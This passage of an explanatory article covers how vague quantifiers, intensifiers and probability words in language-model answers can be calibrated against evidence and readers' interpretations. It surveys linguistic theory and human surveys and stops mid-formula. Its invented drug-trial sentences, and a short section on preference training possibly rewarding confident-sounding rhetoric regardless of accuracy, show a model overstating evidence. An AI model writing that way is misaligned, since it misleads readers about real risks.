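# Calibration of vague quantifiers and rhetorical intensifiers in the answers of language models

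## The words in question and what it means for them to be calibrated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often describe amounts, chances and degrees in words rather than figures. A model summarising a medical trial may write "few patients", "a likely benefit" or "very effective" where its source gives percentages. Such a word is calibrated when the quantity readers take it to mean matches the actual quantity in the cases where the model uses it. Linguists and psychologists have studied these words for decades, and computer scientists have recently begun to test how models handle them. Some researchers suspect that models learn emphatic wording from training that rewards the answers people prefer.

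An invented example helps to keep the issues apart. Sixty people take a new drug in a trial, and 9 of them, or 15%, have side effects. A model receives the full results and writes four sentences:

- "Almost no participants had side effects."
- "The drug is largely safe."
- "It is incredibly well tolerated."
- "It is definitely safe."

A reader who never sees the results will probably imagine something better than 9 in 60. If the four sentences do mislead, they do so in different ways, so a test that catches one may miss the others.

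### Four classes of word

"Almost no" and "largely" are vague quantifiers, words for an amount or share with no sharp numerical boundary. "More than half" is a precise quantifier because its boundary is exactly 50%. Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues (2024) illustrate vagueness with exam results in *Most quantifiers have many meanings*: anyone who accepts that "many" students failed when 20% did will probably accept it at 19% as well. It can also be unclear what "largely" is a share of. If "the drug is largely safe" means that it is safe for most patients, a figure of 51 out of 60 participants supports the claim. But a count of participants with side effects hardly bears on the claim if it means that the drug is safe in most respects, such as its effects on the heart, the liver and sleep.

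None of the four sentences contains a verbal probability expression, which is a word or phrase for a chance. An example is "unlikely" in "A new patient is unlikely to have side effects." A writer could use either "almost no" or "unlikely" on the basis of the same 15%, but would use "almost no" to describe the people in the trial and "unlikely" to predict what will happen to somebody outside it.

"Incredibly" is an intensifier, an adverb that raises the degree of a quality. "Definitely" is a certainty marker, which signals how sure the speaker is. Certainty markers are either strengtheners, which raise the expressed certainty, or hedges, which lower it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give the examples "I am sure that you misunderstood this paragraph", which has a strengthener, and "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which has a hedge. Deleting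 "definitely" from "The drug is definitely safe" leaves the same claim, stated less insistently, whereas deleting "incredibly" from "The drug is incredibly safe" leaves a weaker claim about the drug. Assertiveness is how confident a whole passage sounds to a reader, whichever words produce the effect. A passage can sound confident without any certainty marker, as the flat sentence "The drug is safe" does.

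Probability expressions and certainty markers overlap. In "The capital of Australia is likely Canberra", the word "likely" can only express the speaker's confidence, because no chance event is involved. Researchers often pool the two classes for this reason. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, list 115 expressions with the values people give them, from "impossible" at 0 through "tossup" at 0.50 to "definite" at 0.99. Pooling does little harm when the only issue is whether an answer is right, but it does more harm with the drug trial, where a model can be entirely sure that a chance is small.

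Most studies of these four classes concern probability expressions and certainty markers. Fewer concern quantifiers, and hardly any concern intensifiers in models' free-form answers.

### Three questions about the same answer

A researcher can test whether a model understands a word as people do by asking it for a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models place eleven probability expressions on a scale from 0 to 100. The models placed "possible" at about 51 on average, against about 37 in an established human benchmark. This kind of result shows only how models interpret a word, so it doesn't tell us when a model will write "possible" in its own answers.

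To test whether a word fits the evidence, a researcher has to know the true quantity. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) knew it because they drew lists of risk estimates from distributions they had set. They gave the lists to nine models, which had to choose a description from a fixed range running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

Faithfulness to confidence is agreement between how sure an answer sounds and how confident the model is in it. That confidence can be measured by the probability the model assigns to its answer, or by how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compares such a measure of "internal certainty" with the assertiveness of the text.

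An answer can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose readers take "almost no" to mean about 4%. A model that also gives 4% when asked what the phrase means, but then uses it for 9 participants in 60 (15%), defines the phrase as readers do and misapplies it. Another model might define "almost no" as 15%. Using the phrase for the same result would then fit the model's own definition but still misinform readers.

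"Definitely safe" can match the model's confidence but overstate the evidence. If the model answers "safe" all twenty times it is asked, then by that measure "definitely" is faithful to its confidence. But a trial of sixty people would usually miss a harm that affects one patient in a thousand. The sentence also turns a finding about sixty people into a claim about the drug in general. That is an overgeneralisation, a claim broader than its source supports, and removing "definitely" would not fix it. Conversely, "Perhaps 9 of the 60 had side effects" hedges a figure that the results state outright, but the hedge is faithful if the model's repeated answers vary between 9 and 6.

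Duan and colleagues found some evidence that knowing what people mean by uncertainty markers is not enough to interpret a model's use of them. They prompted two models to include these markers in their answers, then used the values people assign to the markers to predict which answers were right. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight pairings of a model with a set of questions, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

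Authors do not share one vocabulary for calibration. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues use "calibration" to mean a fit between words and data. Ghafouri and colleagues use "epistemic calibration" mainly for the fit between wording and internal certainty, though one of their definitions includes actual correctness. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use "faithfulness" for how little it would surprise readers to learn whether an answer was true. This measure does not depend on the model's own confidence.

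### Calibration in numbers

The idea comes from forecasts that carry a number. In an example from Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, a radiologist gives each patient in a group a 30% probability of pneumonia. The radiologist is calibrated if 30% of those patients turn out to have it. The usual summary of failure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between the confidence and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, giving large groups more weight:

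$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{share true}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $N$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the error is 0.10. Calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. A radiologist who gave every patient the clinic's average rate of disease would be calibrated, but the estimates would not help anyone decide whom to treat.

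A word has no number attached, so someone must assign one, and a single number may be the wrong choice. Wang and colleagues point out that a speaker may use "high confidence" for a whole range, such as 80% to 100%, and that people disagree about where the range lies. They therefore represent each phrase as a distribution. The one for "maybe" peaks at 50% and falls off on both sides. Yeh and colleagues extend the approach from single phrases to whole statements. The mean of their distribution is the average confidence readers perceive, and its concentration shows how much readers agree.

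### Three ways to score a word

The simplest test of calibration is whether the sentence is true. In *Probabilistic pragmatics explains gradience and focality in natural language quantification*, van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland set out the textbook semantics, in which "most S are P" is true when more members of S are P than are not. If 51 participants had no side effects and 9 did, "Most participants had no side effects" is true and "No participants had side effects" is false.

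"Almost no" is harder because the scorer has to choose a threshold. The model's sentence is false if the threshold is 5%, which allows 3 participants out of 60, but true if it is 20%, which allows 12. Even "most" is less settled than textbooks suggest. Ramotowska and colleagues found an average threshold of 52.9% among 71 people, with one group of ten nearer 62%. The test is also lenient, since "Some participants had side effects" is true whether 9 or 59 of the 60 had them. Van Tiel and colleagues examine a rival view, in which a quantifier's meaning centres on a typical case, perhaps 75% for "most". They found that truth conditions explain people's choice of words equally well, but only if the model of the speaker includes a preference for informative words over merely true ones. A scorer who checks only for truth will therefore pass sentences that are true but uninformative.

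A scorer can instead check whether words that imply more go with larger quantities. Suppose a model describes four trials, writing "almost no" for side-effect rates of 2% and 15%, and "few" for rates of 10% and 30%. Pairing each "almost no" with each "few" gives four pairs. The "few" trial has the higher rate in every pair except 15% and 10%, so the score is 3/4. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues use a version of this count, the Jonckheere–Terpstra statistic divided by its maximum, with half a point for ties. They lower the score of a model that leaves some of the available words unused, because a model could otherwise do well by using only two safe ones.

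Testing order has the advantage that people agree more on the order of these words than on the numbers they stand for. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports the sequence "a few", "some", "many", "most" among speakers of every language tested except Catalan. However, six of the 71 people in the study by Ramotowska and colleagues had a lower threshold for "many" than for "few". The larger weakness is that testing order ignores how large the quantities are. A model that wrote "almost no" for 40% and "few" for 60% would get full marks because the words are in the right order. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also measured distance by comparing each choice with published reference ranges for the words.

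**By distance.** Let $r_w$ be the share that readers infer, on average, from the word $w$, and let $p_i$ be the true share on the $i$-th of $n$ occasions when the model uses it. Two averages are useful:

$$\text{signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - r_w) \qquad\qquad \text{absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i - r_w\rvert$$

The table applies them to five invented uses of "almost no", again supposing that readers infer 4%.

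| What the model describes with "almost no" | True share | True share minus 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 patients missed a dose | 2% | −2 points |
| 4 of 100 customers returned the product | 4% | 0 |
| 6 of 200 flights left late | 3% | −1 |
| 22 of 200 pupils failed | 11% | +7 |
| 9 of 60 participants had side effects | 15% | +11 |

The signed error is 15/5, or +3 points, and the absolute error is 21/5, or 4.2 points. The positive signed error means that the true shares are higher on average than readers suppose, so "almost no" makes things look rarer than they are. For "almost all", a positive error would mean that the phrase understates how common things are.

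The signed error is more similar to numerical calibration than the absolute error is, because it compares the average true share, 7%, with the 4% that readers expect. However, it can be zero when large errors in opposite directions cancel, which can't happen with the absolute error. Each use of a quantifier can be compared with a true share, so each sentence can have its own score, whereas a phrase such as "I am fairly sure" can be scored only on average because a single answer is either right or wrong.

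A distance score can hide errors. If half the readers infer 2% and half 6%, the customer-returns sentence scores a perfect zero because their errors cancel out, although every reader is off by 2 points. An 11-point error also gets the same score anywhere on the scale, but it matters more near zero than near the middle. Readers who infer 15% when the true figure is 4% expect nearly four times as many people to have side effects. The score also depends on who counts as the reader. Petridis and colleagues gave models a number, asked for a fitting word, and in a separate query asked what number that word stood for. The gap between the two numbers is a distance score in which the model reads its own words, so a small gap shows that the model is consistent, not that it agrees with people.

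### Why intensifiers are harder to score

"Almost no participants" has an obvious scale, the share of participants from 0 to 100%. For "incredibly well tolerated", somebody has to choose a scale, such as how many people had side effects, how severe these were, or how many people left the trial, and these measures may conflict. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, tested forty intensifiers, including "incredibly", by asking people to guess the prices of objects described with phrases such as "very expensive". They chose "expensive" because price has units. For adjectives without convenient units, they asked people to rank the phrases instead.

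Besides a scale, a reader needs a comparison class, the set of things against which to judge the degree. Bennett and Goodman note that "very expensive" implies a different sum for a coffee than for a space station. Speakers usually leave the class unstated. The conference paper *Warm (for winter)* gives the example "It's warm outside", which may mean warm for the year or only warm for the season. In a journal article of the same name, Tessler and Goodman (2022) found that listeners infer the class partly by favouring classes that people mention often. A side-effect rate of 15% might be superb for a chemotherapy drug and poor for a vitamin pill, and the model's sentence does not specify which comparison applies.

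Sources disagree on whether an intensifier expresses a quantity that could be wrong. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) treats "very" as adding emotion without changing whether a sentence is true, but concedes that the boundary between intensifiers and adverbs of degree is blurred. *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021) treats a modifier as changing the degree that the sentence requires, so "extremely tall" requires more height than "somewhat tall". The dispute matters less for calibration than it seems to, because any quantity that readers infer from a word can be wrong, and Bennett and Goodman's participants guessed systematically higher prices for some intensifiers than for others.

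Scoring by order looks the most practical. It tests whether a model keeps "incredibly well tolerated" for drugs that patients tolerate better than those it calls "well tolerated". But it needs an agreed ranking of the words by strength. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase a share of working time, using ten words he had ranked himself, such as "slightly", "moderately" and "drastically". With no starting share given, "moderately" produced a median of 45% and "slightly" 50%. Nobody had checked the ranking against human judgements, so the reversal might be the model's error, or it might be a sign that "moderately" suggests restraint, as Tabach believes. When the instruction gave a starting share of 75%, all ten words produced the same median of 80%.

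### Preference training

Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. Often a second model, the reward model, is trained on people's choices between answers and then scores answers in their place. If people tend to prefer "incredibly well tolerated" to "51 of 60 had no side effects", the training can make such phrases more common even though the evidence has not changed. Ghafouri and colleagues point to research suggesting that the process can reward confident-sounding rhetoric regardless of accuracy. That research concerns how sure an answer sounds, so a preference for intensifiers such as "incredibly" would have to be shown separately.

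## How quantifiers and intensifiers get their strength: linguistic theory

A few quantifiers have exact meanings that can be checked by counting, but "many", "largely", "almost no" and "incredibly" depend on something the listener has to supply, such as what number to expect or what counts as close. Linguists largely agree on how to treat the exact quantifiers but disagree about how intensifiers get their strength.

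### Quantifiers as relations between two sets

"All participants recovered" is true when every member of the set of participants is also in the set of people who recovered. Logicians had studied such relations between sets, called generalised quantifiers, without connecting them to ordinary language. In *Generalized Quantifiers*, Westerståhl credits Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper (1981) and several contemporaries with noticing that these relations are natural meanings for words like "all" and "most".

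Let $n$ be the number of As that are B, and $m$ the number of As that are not.

| Sentence | Relation between the sets | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All A are B | $A \subseteq B$ (A lies wholly inside B) | $m = 0$ |
| Some A are B | $A \cap B \neq \emptyset$ (the sets overlap) | $n > 0$ |
| No A are B | $A \cap B = \emptyset$ (the sets do not overlap) | $n = 0$ |
| Most A are B | $\lvert A \cap B \rvert > \lvert A - B \rvert$ (more As are inside B than outside it) | $n > m$ |

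In the drug trial, let A be the 60 participants and B everybody who had side effects. Then $n$ is 9 and $m$ is 51, so of the four words only "some" gives a true sentence. People outside the trial make no difference, however many of them had side effects. Westerståhl gives the example "Most students smoke", which is equivalent to "Most students are students who smoke", so smokers who are not students are irrelevant. It also doesn't matter which 9 participants had side effects.

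Conditions this exact can be written directly as computer code. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) had language models write sentences about tables of data, using quantifiers such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". The models then wrote Python code that checked each sentence against the rows of its table.

### Why "many", "few" and "largely" have no fixed condition

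The linguist Barbara Partee proposed conditions of a similar form for "many". Schöller and Franke explain in *How many manys?* that she distinguished two readings of "many As are B". The cardinal reading requires a minimum number of As that are B, while the proportional reading requires a minimum share of all As. "Few" has maximums instead. Partee did not say what these values are, and no single share seems to work in all cases.

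Schöller and Franke tested this with 160 recruited participants, who each read 16 short scenarios. In one, there were 12 muffins on a kitchen table, and Ed, "who arrived feeling hungry", ate many of them. Other participants read that Ed arrived feeling full. Everyone then guessed how many muffins Ed ate. Across the scenarios, participants took "many" to mean 73% of the total on average where the context suggested a high number, and 58% where it suggested a low one. With "many of the" in place of "many", the figures were 67% and 58%.

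One way to save a stable meaning for "many" is to fix its threshold on the listener's expectations instead of on the number or share itself. The psychologist Herbert Clark suggested this, and Tim Fernando and Hans Kamp made it precise. "Many A are B" is true when the number of As that are B is at least

$$x_{\min} = \min\{\,n : P(\text{number} \le n) > \theta_{\text{many}}\,\}$$

Here $P$ is what the listener expected beforehand and $\theta_{\text{many}}$ is a constant specific to the word. Suppose the constant is 0.75. A listener might think there is a 70% chance that at most 4 of 60 people taking a vitamin pill will have side effects, and an 80% chance that at most 5 will. "Many" then starts at 5. For a chemotherapy drug, the listener might give those same chances to at most 39 and at most 40 people, so "many" would start at 40. Then 9 people with side effects would count as many for the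 pill but not for the chemotherapy drug.

Schöller and Franke measured people's expectations in a separate experiment and used them to estimate the constant. They concluded that a single value could plausibly work for every context and both of Partee's readings, although models with several values may fit slightly better. On this account, a writer uses "many" to say how a number compares with expectations, so a reader whose expectations differ from the writer's will infer a different number.

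The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) treats some adverbs as quantifiers, so that "Dogs never meow" means roughly that no dogs meow. "Largely" may work in a similar way, as an adverb related to "most". But "most" comes before a noun that names the set to count, as in "most patients". "The drug is largely safe" has no such noun, so it can be unclear what "largely" is a share of.

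### How listeners get from "some" to "not all"

"Some participants had side effects" is true even if all 60 had them, yet most people who heard it would assume that some participants had none. Listeners infer this from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity, the principle that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the occasion requires, rather than from the literal meaning of "some". "All" would have been more informative, so a speaker who avoided it presumably doesn't believe that all the participants had side effects. If the speaker also knows the results, listeners can conclude that not all of them did.

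A speaker can cancel the inference from "some" to "not all" without contradiction. Penka's *Almost there* gives the example of saying that Bill not only ate some of the cake but ate all of it. A Horn scale, named after Laurence Horn, is a series of words in which each stronger word entails the weaker ones. Penka's scale for quantifiers is "some", "several", "many", "half", "most", "all".

### What "almost" adds to "no"

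Penka also uses scales to explain "almost". If $p$ is a statement such as "100 people died", then

$$\text{almost } p \iff p \text{ is false, and some } q \text{ close to } p \text{ on the scale is true}$$

If "close" means within 10%, "Almost 100 people died" is true for 90 to 99 deaths. It is false for 105, because "100 people died" would then be true. "Almost nobody called" requires that at least one person called, but no more than a small number. The formula also explains why "almost many students" sounds wrong. "Many" has no definite place on the scale, so it isn't clear what would count as close to it. "Almost" needs a precise word such as "no", "half" or "all", and the resulting phrase is vague.

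A margin of 10% cannot define how close to "no" a quantity must be to count as "almost no", because 10% of zero is zero. Penka relies instead on the neighbouring expressions "a few", "a couple" and "several", which are vague themselves. Collins (2022), in *Scalar Modifiers of Quantifier Phrases*, treats "almost nobody" as a quantifier near "nobody" on a scale. Collins suggests that it might mean 5% of the guests if a host invited 100 people, but adds that nearness depends on the goals and beliefs of the speaker and hearer. Neither account settles whether 9 participants in 60 are few enough for "almost no"; answering that requires measurements of how readers understand the phrase.

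Linguists also disagree about whether "not quite" is part of the meaning of "almost" or something listeners infer. Pozzan and Schweitzer, in *Not Nearly Synonymous*, call this the polar component and call the part that conveys closeness the proximal component. Penka finds the polar component very hard to cancel, since it is odd to say that Bill almost swam the English Channel and in fact did swim it. Collins replies that it can be cancelled with quantifiers, as in "Almost everybody showed up. In fact, everybody did." When nobody in a trial had side effects, the sentence "Almost no participants had side effects" is false if the polar component is part of the meaning, and true but misleading if listeners only infer it. A calibration score that compares the true share with the share readers infer will show the same error in both cases.

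### A model in which intensifiers differ only in cost

Adjectives such as "expensive" also have thresholds. A laptop is expensive if its price is above some value $\theta$, which listeners infer from the context. On an older account, "very" applies such a threshold again, so a very expensive laptop is expensive compared with other expensive laptops. Bennett and Goodman point out that this does not explain why "phenomenally expensive" is stronger than "very expensive". Norman Cliff measured adverbs as multipliers, and one could similarly give each intensifier its own fixed strength. But English has a great many intensifiers and people readily invent new ones, so Bennett and Goodman looked for a simpler explanation.

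Bennett and Goodman propose that intensifiers add nothing to the literal meaning. "Expensive", "very expensive" and "phenomenally expensive" all mean that the price is above a threshold, and the listener infers a separate threshold for each phrase. The phrases differ in how much effort they take to produce. Bennett and Goodman say they take this strong view "for rhetorical purposes", and think it highly likely that some intensifiers have other aspects of meaning.

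Their model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who hears phrase $u_i$, knows its threshold $\theta_i$, and works out how likely each price $d$ is:

$$P_{L_0}(d \mid u_i, \theta_i) \propto P(d)\cdot \delta_{d>\theta_i}$$

$P(d)$ is the probability of a price $d$ before anyone speaks. The term $\delta_{d>\theta_i}$ is 1 for prices above the threshold and 0 for the rest, and the sign $\propto$ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose prices are low, middle or high with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold between low and middle rules out the low prices, which leaves probabilities of 2/3 for middle and 1/3 for high. A threshold between middle and high leaves only the high prices.

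The speaker knows the actual price and weighs how well each phrase would inform the literal listener against its cost $C(u_i)$:

$$U(u_i \mid d, \vec\theta) = \ln P_{L_0}(d \mid u_i, \theta_i) - C(u_i) \qquad\qquad P_{S_1}(u_i \mid d, \vec\theta) \propto e^{\lambda U(u_i \mid d, \vec\theta)}$$

$U$ is the usefulness of the phrase, and $\vec\theta$ is the set of thresholds for all the phrases. The number $\lambda$ sets how reliably the speaker chooses the most useful phrase.

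To see the effect of cost, suppose the price is high and a speaker with $\lambda = 5$ chooses between "expensive", at a cost of 0, and "incredibly expensive", at a cost of 1. The threshold for "expensive" lies between low and middle. If "incredibly expensive" has the same threshold, the adverb adds cost without information, and the speaker chooses the longer phrase less than 1% of the time. If its threshold lies between middle and high, the adverb raises the first term of $U$ from $\ln(1/3)$, or about −1.10, to 0. This gain slightly outweighs the extra cost, and the speaker chooses the longer phrase about 62% of the time.

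A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice:

$$P_{L_1}(d, \vec\theta \mid u_i) \propto P(d)\cdot P_{S_1}(u_i \mid d, \vec\theta)$$

This listener starts by treating all thresholds as equally likely. When the listener hears a costly phrase, it gives more weight to the combinations of price and thresholds that would have made the phrase worth the speaker's effort. The costly phrase usually has a high threshold in those combinations, so the listener infers a high price. Bennett and Goodman simulated three phrases with costs of 1, 5 and 10, and the listener interpreted the costlier ones as more extreme. In a further simulation, the expected price rose roughly linearly with cost.

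### Testing the cost model with prices

Bennett and Goodman measured the effort of using an intensifier by its length in syllables and its rarity in a large collection of web text. Their measures include "very" (two syllables, about 293 million occurrences), "extremely" (three, 22 million), "incredibly" (four, 4.4 million), and "phenomenally" (five, 0.12 million). If only length and rarity mattered, these words would increase in strength in that order.

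For the price guesses, they recruited 30 people and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. Each participant guessed the price of a laptop, a watch and a coffee maker with each of the forty intensifiers, for 120 estimates per person. Participants guessed higher prices for longer and rarer intensifiers. In the fitted model, an extra syllable was associated with a price about 9% higher and a tenfold drop in frequency with a price about 13% higher, with the other factor held at its average. Length and rarity also reinforced each other.

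However, length and rarity explained only 1.5% of the variance in the logarithms of the prices. The figure rose to 72% when the analysis also accounted for differences between participants and between products, so the weak result is partly due to people's very different ideas of what a watch or a coffee maker costs. The second experiment avoided this problem by asking people to rank phrases, ten at a time, with the adjectives "old", "expensive", "beautiful" and "tall". Length and rarity explained 18% of the variance there, which is much more but hardly supports Bennett and Goodman's conclusion that a "major portion" of an intensifier's meaning comes from its form and frequency.

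The direction of causation is also uncertain. Rarity may make a word strong, but a strong word may also be rare because people seldom describe anything extreme enough to need it. Bennett and Goodman acknowledge this problem and note that it is less serious for word length.

### Whether the adverb's own meaning matters

Nouwen (2024) argues in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers* that cost cannot fully explain an intensifier's strength, because strength also depends on the adjective the intensifier comes from. Adverbs from negative adjectives, such as "terribly" and "horribly", tend to express a high degree, while "pretty" and "fairly", which come from positive adjectives, express a moderate one. Nouwen's explanation, the "Goldilocks effect", is that extremes are usually unpleasant, whereas a nice day is warm but not too warm. "Terribly" no longer implies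 that anything is terrible, as "terribly nice" shows, but it still expresses the high degree that went with its literal meaning. If intensifiers had no meaning of their own, we would not expect their strength to depend on their origins in this way.

In Nouwen's analysis, "horribly warm" means both that it is warm and that it is horrible for it to be as warm as it is, and each condition has its own threshold. Very cold days are horrible too, but they aren't warm, so the phrase applies only to the hot end of the scale. "Pleasantly warm" applies to a range in the middle.

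Nouwen asked 61 people what temperature they would infer if someone said "It's [adverb] warm today" on a spring day in New York, for each of 24 adverbs. Nouwen used a published word list to score how positive the adjective underlying each adverb is. More positive adjectives went with lower inferred temperatures (a rank correlation of −0.73). Most of the adverbs fell into two clusters, one clearly positive and one clearly negative, so the result is weak evidence about differences within each cluster. "Warm" also suits the theory unusually well because too much warmth is unpleasant, whereas it is harder to imagine patients tolerating a drug too well. Nouwen accepts that one adjective may not represent the rest.

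The two accounts are partly compatible. Nouwen calls the Goldilocks effect a tendency and names exceptions, such as "amazingly" and "tremendously", which are strong without being negative. Nouwen also says swear words are strong because they are marked, or out of the ordinary, which is close to Bennett and Goodman's idea. Bennett and Goodman left out adverbs that mainly express feeling, such as "depressingly", where an effect of evaluation should be easiest to see.

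"Incredibly" should be strong on either account. Nouwen lists "unbelievably" among intensifiers that concern what is possible or likely, and "incredibly" presumably belongs there too. An incredibly expensive laptop would have a price that is hard to believe, and therefore near the top of the scale. In the cost model, "incredibly" is strong because it is long and fairly rare.

### What overuse does to an intensifier

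The accounts seem to differ on what happens when an intensifier becomes common. In the cost model, the word should weaken because it takes less effort to use. On Nouwen's account, a word can keep its strength after its original meaning has faded. Complaints about overuse date back to at least 1754, when Lord Chesterfield, whom Nouwen quotes, complained that fashionable people used "vastly" to mean anything. He had heard a tiny snuff-box called "vastly little".

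Research on Dutch has not settled whether overuse weakens intensifiers. *Ranking Dutch intensifiers* (Richter and van Hout, 2020) describes a proposal that heavy use dilutes intensifiers and so creates demand for new ones. It also reports a study of secondary-school pupils that did not support the proposal, since the pupils rated the intensifiers they thought frequent as stronger. But the pupils also thought those words modern, so the effect of frequency is hard to isolate. Richter and van Hout themselves measure an intensifier's expressive value as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is its share of all the intensifiers in a collection of tweets. "Echt" ("really"), with almost half of the 4,232 uses, scores about 1, and a word that appears once scores about 12. Common words are weak by definition on this measure, so it cannot show that overuse weakens them.

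One consequence of overuse follows from probability alone, whichever theory is right. The example has the same prices as before (low, middle or high, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) and a listener who knows how the speaker uses "incredibly expensive".

| The speaker says "incredibly expensive" of | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| every high price and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| every high price and half of the middle ones | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
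| every high and every middle price | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| everything | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The last three columns give the probability of each price after the listener hears the phrase. If the speaker uses the phrase only for high prices, the listener can be sure the price is high. If the speaker uses it for both middle and high prices, the probability of a high price falls to 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or one third. If the speaker uses it for every price, hearing it doesn't change the probabilities.

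A listener who knows the speaker's habit loses information but is not misled. A listener who still believes the speaker uses the phrase only for high prices will be certain that the price is high, and will be wrong two times out of three if the speaker also uses it for middle prices. The same may happen with a language model that habitually writes "incredibly", but this is an inference that none of these studies of intensifiers tested. Word counts in model prose can show whether models have such a habit. If they do, readers who judge the word by how people normally use it would overestimate what the model describes, and readers who have noticed the habit would learn little from the word.

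## What numbers people attach to the words: surveys and experiments

Researchers have asked people to put numbers on probability words since at least the 1960s, but research on intensifiers mostly measures how strong a phrase feels rather than what quantity a reader infers from it.

### One phrase, read as anything from 20% to 80%

In March 1951 US intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked a few days later what odds they had in mind. Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

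Kent and a colleague drew up a scale in response. They first gave odds to eleven phrases, but decided that neither the evidence nor the readers could support such fine distinctions. Their second version had five bands, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) through "probable" (75%, give or take 12) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that many readers take only a general impression from a text, however carefully the writer chooses the words. Kent admitted this and deplored it.

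David Wark then surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who read the analysts' reports. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most frequent one. Among analysts, 90% of answers were in that range for "probably" and 99% for "almost certainly". The figure was only 53% for "possibly" and 49% for "serious possibility", where the analysts' answers had two separate peaks. The policy officers tended to give lower numbers than the analysts. Their most frequent answer for "highly likely" was 80%, compared with the analysts' 90%.

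### The averages are fairly stable

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected average values for 52 expressions from 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies also differed in their instructions and question formats, yet the averages for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. Even "certain" averaged 95%, and "impossible" averaged 1%. Petridis and colleagues used this collection as their human benchmark and found that models' numbers run somewhat high.

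Two later surveys give similar results. For *Perception of Probability Words*, Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019) surveyed 123 people, mostly undergraduates, through social media. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz, which he describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and Thimons (2026) tabulated answers from 5,174 participants in *Tidy Tuesday*.

| Phrase | Fagen-Ulmschneider: median (middle half of answers) | Kucharski's quiz: median (middle 80% of answers) |
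|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% (1–5) | 2% (1–10) |
| Highly unlikely | 5% (5–10) | 5% (1–20) |
| Unlikely | 20% (10–30) | 20% (5–30) |
| About even | 50% (50–50) | 50% (50–50) |
| Likely | 70% (65–75) | 75% (60–85) |
| Highly likely | 90% (80–95) | 90% (75–95) |
| Almost certain | 95% (90–98) | 95% (90–99) |

The gap between 70% and 75% for "likely" is hardly a disagreement, because about 86% of the answers in the smaller survey were multiples of 5. But both surveys relied on volunteers, and the quiz attracted mainly well-educated native English speakers. Mosteller and Youtz's collection is better evidence that the averages hold across groups, because it covers a range of occupations.

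Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, tested models against Fagen-Ulmschneider's medians as the correct values. They list "almost no chance" as 2%, plus or minus 17 points, apparently a standard deviation. That seems far too wide for a phrase that half the participants placed between 1% and 5%. Four or five people answering about 95%, perhaps because they read the scale backwards, would be enough to produce it. In Kucharski's much larger sample, the standard deviation is 6 points. But a range of 1% to 10% still spans a tenfold difference, and a patient who infers 1% may well make a different decision about a drug from one who infers 10%.

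### Why the average reader is a poor guide to the others

"Possible" was an exception in Mosteller and Youtz's collection because it meant distinctly different things to different people. According to Petridis and colleagues, answers split between values near zero and values near 50%. Ulmer and colleagues give a range of 17% to 89% from studies of how people interpret and use the word. Kent had already noted that "possible" can cover everything not ruled out, or can mean a low chance, as in the series "certain, probable, possible". Someone with the first meaning in mind has no particular number to give and may settle on 50%. Wark's method had the same effect because it recorded an answer of "10 to 90" as 50.

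The average can be stable even when readers disagree. If a third of readers take "possible" to mean 10% and two-thirds take it to mean 50%, the average will be about 37% in every sample with the same mixture, although no reader takes the word to mean 37%.

A little algebra shows what this does to calibration. Let $p$ be the true chance, $x_i$ the chance that reader $i$ infers from the word, $\bar{x}$ the average of these inferences and $s$ their standard deviation. Then the average squared error over $N$ readers is

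$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-p)^2 = (\bar{x}-p)^2 + s^2$$

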